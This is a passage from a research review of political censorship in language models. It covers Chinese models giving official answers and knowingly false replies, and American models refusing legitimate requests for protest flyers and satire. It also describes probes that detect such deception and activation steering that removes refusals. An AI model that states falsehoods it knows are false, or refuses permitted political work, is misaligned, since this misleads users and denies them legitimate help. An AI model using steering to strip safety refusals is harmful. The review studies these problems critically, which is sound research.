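Excluding Taiwan, 551 of the 5,760 English answers scored 2 or 3, just under 10%. About two-thirds of these abandoned the question completely. Answers about food, geography and education were normal. On political opposition, Kimi gave official Chinese messages in 69% of its answers and DeepSeek in 19%. CEIAS found that answers varied with the subject of the question but not with whether the country was a friend or rival of China.

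In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, the country made an enormous difference. The two results can both be true because the experiments measured different behaviour. A model may help a Canadian with a petition and still recite a slogan when asked how Canada treats its opposition. CEIAS also didn't include China, so its experiment can't show whether questions about China get stricter treatment than questions about other countries.

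Official messages became much more common when CEIAS repeated the questions in Mandarin. The table covers the ten most sensitive subjects.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

The results give only limited support to CEIAS's view that China's AI rules are the likely cause. All four developers operate under the same rules, yet in English Kimi inserted official messages about five times as often as GLM did. The rules may have led some companies to train their models this way, but they can't explain the differences between the companies.

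The results for Taiwan fit a common cause better. Every model gave useless answers to English questions about Taiwan at least half the time, from 50% for GLM to 97.5% for Qwen. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen's answer began with the statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. This pattern could come from a shared legal rule on national unity, or from Chinese training text that uses the same wording everywhere.

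The test had no American or European model for comparison, so it can't show how much of the increase in Mandarin comes from the language alone. CEIAS asked each question once per language and relied on Claude's scores without a blinded human panel. It reached the models through OpenRouter, where providers may add their own instructions. Running the models' published weights on the same questions would remove that uncertainty about added instructions.

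### Taking the politics out of the prompt

A model may refuse a political request for safety reasons, for example if the request involves violence. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate safety from censorship by removing the political content and checking whether the models still refused.

The experiment began with 3,600 prompts. Half came from tweets that X had removed or that governments had asked it to withhold, and half from Promptfoo's list of subjects sensitive in China, which was adapted to six countries. GPT-4o extracted the topics of each prompt and inserted them into a fixed question that asked only whether the model being tested could answer questions about those topics.

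| Model | Refusal rate, original prompt | Refusal rate, rewritten prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled version | 25.8% | 11.8% |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% |

Yadav and colleagues count any refusal of a rewritten prompt as censorship, because the rewriting leaves little harmful intent in the prompt. By that measure, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek censor the most.

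However, the rewriting changed far more than the politics. One original prompt asked for a plan to help American protesters regroup if the police arrested their leaders. A question about whether the model can discuss protests no longer asks for a plan or anything harmful, but it may still be political because protest is a political topic. If a model refuses the original prompt and answers the question, the reason could be the politics, the possible harm or the request for action.

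The study also interprets its results in two incompatible ways. Its introduction treats a fall in refusals as a sign of political censorship, because the fall suggests that the politics caused the refusals. Its main measure instead counts the refusals that remain as censorship. Llama 3.3, whose refusals almost vanished, is therefore one of the most censored models under the first interpretation and the least censored model in the table under the second.

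Llama 3.1's 26.7% is also misleading because it excludes the 87% of rewritten prompts that got an irrelevant or nonsensical reply. Llama openly refused only 3.5% of all the rewritten prompts. The DeepSeek model was one of the distilled versions, which are a poor guide to the full R1.

In a second test, Yadav and colleagues left the prompts unchanged and mathematically removed the concept of politics from the models' internal representation of them. Llama 3.1's refusal rate fell from 63% to 15%, and OLMo's from 21% to 9%. This comes closer to changing a single detail, but the edit may have damaged more than intended, since it stopped Llama Guard, a model built to detect unsafe content, from working at all.

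Changing a question's tone but not its subject is a cleaner way to separate safety refusals from political ones. Frank found that Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only provocative wording, such as a statement calling Xi an authoritarian dictator, whereas Chinese models also refused the neutral question "What happened at Tiananmen Square?" Caution about inflammatory language could explain Phi-4's refusals, but not the Chinese models' refusal of the neutral question. To link that refusal to regulation, researchers would need to compare versions of the same model from before and after its developer prepared it for a Chinese assessment, with nothing else changed.

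## State media in the training data

American and European models such as GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Medium also give answers closer to Beijing's when asked in Chinese, although no Chinese regulator has required this. Their training data may be the reason, because a government that controls its newspapers and censors its critics also shapes much of the text that developers can collect from the web in that country's language.

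Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this explanation in six linked studies, published in Nature as *State media control influences large language models* (2026). They began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and the other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas.

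### Official text in web collections

Developers rarely publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues first searched an open collection called CulturaX. It is built from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that many developers use. They measured how many five-word sequences each of its 189 million Chinese documents shared with the state articles, and counted a match when the overlap passed a threshold. Two assistants checked pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86% involved copying, and the other 95%.

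About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the collection, matched a state article. The same method matched only 0.13% of the collection to Chinese Wikipedia. The share matching a state article was higher among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather stayed near the average.

Only about 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news website. Others came from sites such as a machine manufacturer's, and most shared only some passages with a state article. A developer who excluded every official website would therefore leave most of this text in the collection.

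This may explain why Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found a much smaller share. They counted pages from state media's own websites in another open collection, FineWeb-2, and these made up only 0.2% of the Chinese pages. The share was far larger in some languages with little text online, such as Uyghur (17.8%) and Turkmen (8.3%). The Uyghur figure doesn't measure Beijing's influence, though, because the count includes outlets of many governments, including the American broadcaster Radio Free Asia. State media can also be editorially independent, like the public broadcasters that supply 7.7% of the pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian.

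An open collection can't show what OpenAI or Anthropic trained on, so Waight and colleagues tested five commercial models. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles and about as many typical of other Chinese web text, then gave the models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the state phrases almost word for word, at least as often as they completed the other phrases. Claude Sonnet also closely reproduced the second half of a passage from state news agency Xinhua's report on Xi's 2018 New Year address.

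The models had probably seen the state phrases in training. They are unlikely to have simply guessed the endings, because the state phrases had more possible endings in ordinary Chinese web text than the comparison phrases did. The test can't show how often the models saw the phrases, or whether they learned them from a state newspaper or from someone who copied one.

### Further training on scripted news

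In only one of the six studies did the researchers change a model's training text. They used Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. Separate copies received further training on one of three kinds of Chinese text:

- scripted news
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- general web pages from CulturaX, without those that resembled state articles.

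The researchers then trained every copy to follow instructions, using the same mostly English examples, and asked each one 144 questions about China. They used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the original model's and choose the one more favourable to the Chinese government.

After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer to nearly 80% of the questions in Chinese. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on general web pages both answered yes. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted examples called China a democratic country. The copy trained on unscripted state news also answered no, but described the political system as a hybrid.

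The effect of scripted news spread most to prompts in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the training text. English answers also changed, but less. The newer Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

This experiment shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, but the training conditions were unrealistic. The retrained copies' additional training used only scripted news and came late, when text tends to have more influence. A commercial developer mixes such text with vast amounts of other material. The effect also shrank when the researchers translated the instruction examples into Chinese, so thorough post-training in Chinese may weaken a bias that a commercial model has learned from its training data.

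### Commercial models in Chinese and English

If commercial models have inherited official views from Chinese text, those views should be most visible in their Chinese answers. Waight and colleagues put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants couldn't tell which language each was originally in. The assistants chose the Chinese answer as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries and their leaders, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

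The researchers repeated the test with more models and a different set of questions, using judge models in place of the assistants.

| Model | How often the Chinese answer was more favourable to China |
|---|---:|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States, so Chinese doesn't seem to make models more favorable to governments in general. The judge models came from the same companies as the models they judged, but the results changed little after correction with human labels.

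A second audit used questions from real people. Of these, 822 came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 came from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. The models again favoured China more in Chinese. The researchers' sample suggests that only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat began with a prompt about Chinese politics.

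These tests date from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues replicated the main audit, the phrase test and the comparison of countries below on the newest models available when the paper came out.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the last study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside China. They chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, so that one country's press is likely to influence much of the text in that language. They gave four models 4,941 prompts about these countries, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with RSF's press freedom index.

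For countries with little press freedom, such as Vietnam and Turkmenistan, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable. For the freest countries, the Claude models' answers differed little between the languages, while the GPT models' answers were somewhat more critical in the national language.

Only ten of the 37 countries fall into the index's two lowest categories, and they differ from countries like Sweden in many ways besides press control. Answers about any government might also be more favourable in some languages. To test this, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages and generally didn't find the same link with press freedom. But answers about China were somewhat more favourable in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

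### From correlation to cause

The comparison of countries is correlational, and the searches for copied text and memorised phrases are descriptive. The two audits are experiments, but they change only the language of the question. They show that asking in Chinese makes GPT-4o more favourable to China, but not why. People who write in Chinese may be more positive about China than those who write in English, even if they have never seen a government script. The Llama experiment supports this possibility, since even general Chinese web pages made the model somewhat more favourable.

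The studies are more convincing together because they test different steps of the same explanation. State text is common in an open collection of training data, commercial models can recite it, and training on it can change a model's answers. Commercial models' answers also lean in the predicted direction, and a similar pattern appears in other countries. The tone of ordinary Chinese writing could explain the language gap in GPT-4o, but it less easily explains why scripted news shifted Llama's answers more than unscripted news on similar topics, or why the gap in other countries is related to press freedom.

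The chain doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial model. State text might cause most of GPT-4o's language gap or only a small part of it.

State media can also reach a model after training, when a chatbot searches the web. Li and colleagues gave four models state media articles to consult and asked them which country owned each of 251 disputed territories. The answers were less consistent across languages when the models were given only articles from the country whose language the question was in than when they were given articles from all the claimants. The conflict was greatest with English-language outlets aimed at foreigners. A provider can fix this kind of bias by changing the sources its search uses, which is much easier than removing copied passages from a training collection.

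### American models that refuse to criticise authoritarian leaders

In an August Fortune article, Osmonbekov (2026) linked the Nature results to a finding that American models often refuse to criticise authoritarian leaders. That finding comes from a separate study, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions.

In March 2026, the Board asked ten models, eight American and two from DeepSeek, to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about the governments and leaders of ten places. It sent the requests in English from Australia, with the cloud services' optional filters turned off. Five of the places actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The Board also counted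 neutral or flattering flyers as refusals. The models refused 34% of the requests about the first group and 14% about the second.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of requests about the restrictive places and 16% of those about the others. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rates were 30% and 0%. The Board's figures for some other models conflict. In one passage, Gemini 3 Flash refuses none of these requests, but in a comparison of Taiwan with other free places, it refuses a quarter of those about Taiwan. Swapping the Gemini and DeepSeek figures in that comparison makes the numbers agree, so those two figures were probably mislabelled, which wouldn't affect the overall averages.

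The Board doesn't claim to know the cause. Some refusals cited local law, including Thailand's law against insulting the king, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other four free places. Taiwan doesn't punish such criticism, so the model can't simply have been applying local law.

State media is probably not the source of most of these refusals. A Saudi newspaper may praise the crown prince, but it contains no examples of an assistant declining to write a flyer. Caution about danger to users is a more likely source, as it was for the American models in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

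### Inherited bias and deliberate restriction

Bias from training text and deliberate restriction by a provider should leave different traces.

| | If the model inherited the bias | If the provider restricted the model on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| English prompts | Weaker effect than in Chinese | Can be as strong as in Chinese |
| Less sensitive topics | Official tone wherever state text is common | Few restrictions |
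| Form of the reply | Favourable wording, omissions and errors | Refusals, blocks and stock official answers |

Chinese models' refusals in English suggest deliberate restriction. In Pan and Xu's comparison, the language of the question mattered much less than the model's country of origin. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, naming China raised the refusal rate far more in English than in Chinese, the opposite of the pattern expected if the models had inherited their refusals from the training data.

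Favourable wording depends more on language, as we would expect if models inherited it from their training data. In the CEIAS test, Kimi gave official messages on sensitive subjects about twice as often in Mandarin as in English. But inheritance probably doesn't fully explain wording either. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, R1's answer was more favourable to China on 99% of the prompts, and the pattern held in both languages. That figure measures how often R1's answers were more favourable, not by how much.

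The evidence on less sensitive topics also favours deliberate restriction as the explanation for refusals. State text about Xi Jinping is plentiful, so a model trained on it should describe him favourably. Pan and Xu put Xi among their less sensitive subjects, which Chinese models refused much less often than questions about dissidents. Web censorship could leave a model with little training data about a dissident, but that would more naturally lead to a vague or false answer than to a refusal.

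A model may give answers favourable to a government because its training data included state media or because its provider trained it to give them. The form of the answer sometimes helps to distinguish the two. The downloadable R1 gave stock official answers without its usual reasoning beforehand, a pattern it is unlikely to have learned from newspapers.

A bias inherited from training data can also be deliberate. China's standard requires providers to filter their training data, so a company that removes critical articles introduces the bias on purpose. An American company that collects text from China's censored web can end up with a similar bias unintentionally.

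Inheritance from the training data better explains why American models use more favourable wording in Chinese, and it probably adds to the official tone of Chinese models. It explains few refusals and no filter blocks. Deliberate restriction better explains why Chinese models refuse much more often than American ones, but a single refusal about China is weak evidence of such restriction, since Claude and Llama refuse such requests too. To measure each effect, a developer would have to train one model with state text and another without, then test both before and after the same political post-training.

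## What restricted models know but do not say

A chatbot that gives a false account of the Tiananmen Square protests may never have learned a true one, because censors removed it from the training text. Or it may have learned what happened, but later training made it unlikely to say so. The user sees the same reply in both cases. One model in Pan and Xu's comparison described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist, and the reply doesn't show whether the model lacked the facts about him or had been trained not to state them.

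Researchers can often tell whether an open-weight model lacks a fact or knows it but does not state it. They change the conditions under which the model answers, without giving it any information about the subject. If it then writes that police detained Liu Xiaobo in 2008 because he had helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms, it must have learned this in training. A model "knows" a fact if it can reliably produce the fact when nobody supplies it. If the fact never appears, the model may lack it, or the researchers may not have found the right conditions.

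Earlier tests had also given some evidence that models withhold knowledge. R1's visible reasoning sometimes covered a subject that its answer avoided, and three Chinese models could correctly classify political requests that they refused to help with.

### Ninety questions that produce false answers

Researchers who study dishonesty in AI usually train a model to hide something and then try to uncover it, but these planted secrets can be unusually easy to find. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses Chinese models instead because they were already restricted.

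OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including Falun Gong, Tibet and the Great Leap Forward. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 (false) to 100 (correct). The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, using ten to tune their methods and 90 to test them.

Refusals scored 50, so a question that Qwen always refused was unlikely to be selected. On the final 90 questions, Qwen refused or deflected only 6.4% of the time, but 36.6% of its replies contradicted at least one established fact. These rates don't measure how often Qwen is wrong about Chinese politics in general, because the researchers chose questions that had drawn false answers. The questions are useful because Qwen also answered many of them correctly some of the time.

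The researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini each question 20 times to establish the facts. They kept a fact if it appeared at least three times and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged it correct, which left more than 1,500 facts. Gemini also graded the tested models' replies, giving each an "honesty score" from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness.

American models therefore supplied the facts, checked them and graded the answers. This matters little for the year Falun Gong's founder left China, but more for a "fact" that is partly a judgement, such as the claim that the lack of a transparent investigation deepened public suspicion after police used force at a Hong Kong metro station.

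### Bringing the facts out

Casademunt and colleagues compared four broad kinds of intervention:

- instructions to be honest, or unrelated examples of accurate answers
- changes to the format of the text, so that it looks less like an ordinary chat
- further training on honesty about unrelated subjects
- changes to the model's internal activity while it writes.

The table gives results for Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B. A false reply is one that contradicts at least one fact.

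| Condition | Qwen3-32B, honesty score | Qwen3-32B, false replies | Qwen3-VL-8B, honesty score | Qwen3-VL-8B, false replies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| Instruction to be honest | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 | 36.2% |
| Unrelated accurate examples | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |
| Different text format | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |
| Honesty training | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
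| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 94.0 | 3.9% | 94.0 | 3.9% |

Telling the smaller model to give complete and accurate information barely improved its score, and its refusal rate doubled to 35%. Other methods did much better, but none eliminated false replies.

The changes were larger in more capable models. With a different text format, the honesty score of a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 15.3 to 82.6, and its share of false replies fell from 37.6% to 5.6%. The score of Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger Qwen model, rose from 27.1 to 75.6.

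To estimate how much a model knew, the researchers pooled ten replies to each question and checked whether the model stated each fact more often than it contradicted it. Qwen3-VL-8B did so for 26.5% of the facts in its ordinary replies and for 73.2% after honesty training. At least 47% of the facts were therefore ones the model knew but did not reliably state in its ordinary replies. The same calculation gives at least 66% for R1 and at least 17% for Qwen3-32B.

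Some of those facts may have been left out because the original replies were short, not for political reasons. Changing the format made replies much longer. The contradictions are better evidence because length can't explain them. R1 contradicted 24.8% of the facts more often than it stated them, and changing the format cut that share to 2.0%.

A model that was only guessing would rarely get names and dates right, and the honesty training contained nothing about the sensitive topics. Both points count against the objection that the model might take a new format as a hint that the official answer is wrong and write the opposite.

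Some of the methods may work more by weakening the restriction than by encouraging honesty. Putting random chat unrelated to truthfulness before the question also raised Qwen3-32B's score. Further training on ordinary chat helped too. The restriction may be strongest when a sensitive question opens a conversation, if the developer trained it that way.

### Reading a model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer represents every fragment as a list of numbers, called activations. In Qwen3-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record its activations.

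A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h values are the activations. Training sets the weights (w) and the constant (b) so that, for example, false statements get high scores and true ones get low scores. If the probe also works on subjects outside its training examples, the model's activations probably separate true from false in a fairly general way.

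A perfect probe score can be meaningless. Frank trained probes to distinguish 24 politically sensitive questions from 24 ordinary ones, and they scored 100% in all nine models tested. But probes that distinguished food from technology also scored 100%, as did probes in Qwen3-8B after Frank randomly shuffled the political labels. With thousands of numbers to weight and only 48 examples, a probe can fit any labels.

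A better test is to train the probe on five sensitive subjects and try it on a sixth. In this test, Frank's probes were right 94% to 100% of the time at the best layer in eight models, including 99% in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Because a probe can detect political sensitivity in an American model too, its success is not evidence that a developer has restricted the subject.

Detecting falsehood is more informative. Casademunt and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements (one was about the world's largest mammal) that followed an instruction to be accurate or inaccurate. They then applied the probe to replies on the censored topics. They also asked each Qwen model to judge its own replies, presented as if another model had written them.

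| Detector | Qwen3-32B, false replies caught | Qwen3-32B, truthful replies wrongly flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B, false replies caught | Qwen3-VL-8B, truthful replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.8% | 6.1% | 99.1% | 6.5% |
| The same Qwen model | 80.9% | 8.3% | 95.5% | 29.0% |
| Probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 68.7% | 3.2% |

Qwen3-32B was nearly as good as the American model at identifying its own false replies. It usually classified the official account as false when asked to judge it. This shows more than an ability to produce the facts, because a model trained on both state newspapers and foreign encyclopedias could repeat either account without treating one as more accurate.

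The wording of the request mattered a great deal. When asked directly whether its last reply had been inaccurate, Qwen3-VL-8B reported a problem in 20.5% of the false replies and 51.6% of the truthful ones, which is worse than guessing. The test left out replies on which the measures of honesty disagreed, so a detector would probably do worse across all of a chatbot's replies.

### Stronger probes on the same questions

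In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained more powerful probes on 163,016 conversations in which the text itself or common knowledge shows whether the last statement is true. For example, an assistant might misreport a result it received earlier. They then tested the probes on Casademunt and colleagues' 90 questions, using five Qwen3.5 models and Kimi K3.

The researchers wanted to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. They established a model's belief with a separate multiple-choice test, in which it had to give the same answer ten times out of ten when nothing pushed it towards another. For the political questions, the labels came only from a judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

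The judge scored each reply from 0 to 100 for deceptiveness. A reply that acknowledged what independent sources widely report scored low, even if it also gave Beijing's position. A reply that flatly denied well-documented events, or insisted that the official view was the only valid one, scored above 90. The researchers counted replies scoring above 90 as deceptive and those below 10 as truthful, and discarded the rest along with all refusals.

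The researchers followed each reply with a question about whether it had been truthful, then compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". In every model with at least nine billion parameters (weights), all four kinds of probe ranked a random deceptive reply above a random truthful one at least 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the smallest model, with two billion parameters, the probes did so only 61% to 80% of the time.

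A probe also needs a cut-off to be useful as an alarm. With cut-offs set on unrelated honest examples, two of the four kinds of probe caught 86% to 100% of the deceptive replies from the four larger Qwen models and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the truthful ones. On Kimi K3, two kinds caught every deceptive reply, but the other two caught only 43% and 17%.

These results look better than they would on ordinary replies, because 81% to 92% of each model's answers fell between the two labelling cut-offs. The paper's example of a deceptive reply scored 85, so it wouldn't have counted as deceptive in the test.

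A more serious problem is that each model's truthful replies came from only 2 to 22 of the 90 questions. If most of those replies concerned one or two subjects, a probe could have distinguished those subjects from the others rather than truth from falsehood. The paper gives one pair of replies to the same question, about Hong Kong's 2019 district elections, and the probe ranks them correctly. Ruling out this explanation would take many more such pairs.

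A probe may not always be necessary. Hollinsworth and colleagues also measured how strongly each model favoured "No" over "Yes" when asked whether its reply had been truthful. This comparison ranked the replies correctly 70% to 96% of the time in the Qwen models and almost perfectly in Kimi K3.

All these tests start with subjects that researchers already suspect a developer has restricted. Finding an unknown restriction is harder. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that ranks prompts by signs of hidden behaviour in a model's activations, without examining its replies. The method's best scores for censored topics were 0.54 for Qwen2.5 and 0.22 for a DeepSeek model, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and random order scores 0.16. The method worked much better on behaviours that researchers had planted.

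### Refusal as a separate internal feature

A probe can show that a pattern of activity accompanies refusal, but not that the pattern causes it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activity and see whether the replies change, a method known as steering. They find a direction by taking the difference between the model's average activations on requests it refuses and on requests it answers, then shift its activity either way along that direction.

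Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, pushed the internal activity of eight open-weight models toward or away from refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, pushing away from refusal cut the average probability of refusing one set of harmful requests from 91% to 6%. Pushing toward refusal raised the average probability of refusing one set of harmless requests from 1% to 100%. An effect in both directions is strong evidence that the activity helps cause refusals. The method also worked in Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, so the mechanism is not limited to Chinese models or political subjects. Cyberey and Evans note that whether people call a restriction safety or censorship depends on their values.

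They found a second direction in smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Like the full R1, these models skipped their usual reasoning on some sensitive questions, and steering could restore it. But Naseh and colleagues found almost no restrictions in distilled models, so the effect may depend on the questions or how researchers present them.

*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) tested whether political and safety refusals can be removed separately, which would be impossible if they had exactly the same internal cause. The tests used three Qwen models, 340 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics and 100 harmful requests.

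The researchers could not count these models' refusals by searching for stock phrases. Qwen3-Next-80B often avoided a question in fluent official prose. One such reply described public discourse in China as "vibrant" and praised an internet guided by socialist core values. The researchers therefore used a judge model that also counted deflections, omissions and official answers as refusals. The table uses this broad definition.

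| Model | Political prompts, before | Political prompts, after | Harmful requests, before | Harmful requests, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, 80 billion parameters | 92% | 24% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen, 4 billion, reasoning version | 81% | 35% | 98% | 78% |
| Qwen, 4 billion, standard version | 89% | 33% | 99% | 55% |

In the large model, steering removed most of the political refusals and left the safety refusals intact, so the two kinds of refusal are at least partly separate. In the small models, steering also removed many safety refusals. García-Ferrero and colleagues suspect that small models represent all kinds of refusal in much the same way.

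Size can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers tried eight versions of their method on the large model and only one kept safety refusals at 99%. The other seven reduced them to between 81% and 92%. The separation is also less clean than it looks in the table. The researchers considered a refusal rate of 30% to 40% reasonable for the political prompts, because some of them incite insurrection. The steered model refused only 24%, so it probably answered some they would have wanted it to refuse.

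Steering can add restrictions too, but not very precisely. The researchers raised the large model's refusal rate on world politics from 25% to 72%, and its refusals of ordinary requests rose modestly. When they pushed for 100%, it refused most ordinary requests as well.

García-Ferrero and colleagues didn't measure whether the new answers were accurate, and removing a refusal doesn't guarantee a true answer. Frank removed the direction associated with political sensitivity from four models. Three then gave accurate answers, but the fourth often described other historical events instead of the ones in question, and 72% of its answers were invented. In that model, the restriction and the facts seem to share some internal activity. Frank also found that a direction taken from one model was useless in another, so a result for Qwen may not hold for DeepSeek or Kimi.

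### Where the restriction came from

Most of this evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen models. Both models in the main honesty test were Qwen models, as were all three in García-Ferrero and colleagues' study and five of the six in the political test of the stronger probes.

The effect of text format suggests that post-training is involved, since models learn to answer in chat form at that stage. A bias that came only from newspapers and websites should depend less on whether the text looks like a chat. But the experiments changed finished models and didn't compare them with copies from before post-training, so they can't show which examples produced the restriction, who chose those examples or whether a regulator had asked for the restriction.

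A company could give its model a political restriction by accident if it uses another developer's model to write routine training examples. When Casademunt and colleagues gave Qwen further training on a standard set of chat questions, its answers on the censored topics became more truthful. When they used the same questions with replies written by DeepSeek, Qwen's answers became less truthful. Aleph Alpha suspects that Nvidia accidentally restricted Nemotron in this way.

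## Why it is hard to hold a model to an official position

A restricted model often still contains facts its developer wants it to leave out, so the restriction has to work every time someone asks about them. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) compare the main methods of restriction by cost, by how easily a developer can change them and by how deeply they affect the model.

| Method | Computing needed | Ease of change | Depth of effect |
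|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training text | Very high | Moderate to difficult | Fundamental |
| Post-training | Moderate to high | Moderate | Persistent |
| System prompts and filters | Negligible to moderate | Easy | Superficial |

The methods that a developer can change quickly affect the model least. This makes it hard to enforce an official position, which has to hold firmly but may change by next month.

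### Removing text and adding it

Filtering the training text can keep a fact out of a model because, as Ball and Hackemann point out, a model can't produce information missing from its training text unless later training or the conversation supplies it. Keyword lists and blocked websites work best against a name or a single event. Viewpoints are harder to remove because they have no fixed vocabulary, so a developer needs a classifier to find them.

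Filtering training data always leaves some unwanted text behind. China's standard recommends that at least 98% of the data pass a software check, and a collection of a billion documents could meet that mark with 20 million bad ones left in it. Removing too much also causes problems, because a model trained on no text about a banned protest may invent an account of it and may fail to recognise a disguised question about it.

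A developer can also add official text to a model's training data. In *Adversarial Alignment* (2026), Gao, Liu and colleagues at Minzu University of China in Beijing further trained a Chinese version of Meta's Llama 3 on 33.7 GB of official news, government websites, regulations, meeting records and books. They then trained it to answer questions and rebut statements, using material such as the remarks of foreign ministry spokespeople. They called the resulting model VC-LLM, for "value-consistent".

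The test had 174 questions about sovereignty, human rights, religion, politics and ethnicity. A judge model gave each answer up to 5 points for agreeing with China's mainstream values. A neutral answer got 3 and a reply that avoided the question got 0.

| Model | Average score, Chinese | Average score, English |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 2.86 | 2.10 |
| Llama-3-Chinese, a related chat model | 2.75 | 2.36 |
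| VC-LLM before its last training stage | 3.72 | 2.06 |
| VC-LLM after its last training stage | 4.80 | 4.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unchanged | 4.21 | 3.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after the same last stage | 4.86 | 4.87 |

The official text and the first round of examples seem to have moved VC-LLM's Chinese answers considerably closer to the official position. In English, VC-LLM still scored slightly below the related chat model.

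### Training on approved answers

The improvement in English came from the last stage. One model wrote provocative questions about subjects such as Taiwan, a larger one answered them from the Chinese government's point of view, and a third removed answers that were evasive, incomplete or off-message. This produced 64,238 examples in both languages. The examples also worked on Qwen, which had not gone through VC-LLM's earlier stages, so examples of the desired answers probably matter more than a large volume of official text.

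These are among the best results any developer has published for mandated answers, but the test was fairly easy. Gao and colleagues trained and tested on the same five subjects, and they scored single answers rather than conversations. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, so in the last row of the table it graded a retrained copy of itself. Its scores were identical to human graders' about 87% of the time.

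A model that scores high for keeping to the official position can still get facts wrong. On the 1969 border clash with the Soviet Union at Zhenbao Island, VC-LLM kept to the Chinese position but gave the wrong time and place for the fighting.

Companies may need many examples. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 report that the CAC required providers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. Those numbers are at least ten times the minimums in the published standard. About half of the questions to refuse concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

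Software can write the examples quickly, but checking them is slow. The State Administration for Market Regulation's standard calls for a person to approve every item of safety training data. At a minute each, checking 64,238 examples would take more than 1,000 hours, and reviewers would have to repeat some of that work whenever the position changed.

Training can also fail because the examples are poor. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* reports that training models on safe answers from DeepSeek-R1 did little for their safety until the researchers dealt with five risky patterns in those examples. The study concerned safety in general, but a company copying official answers from another model could have the same problem.

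Developers know that rewording a question may bypass post-training. Yu found in DeepSeek's early technical reports that the company had set up a 20-person group to write safety test cases and vary the wording of each question.

### Filters and approved text

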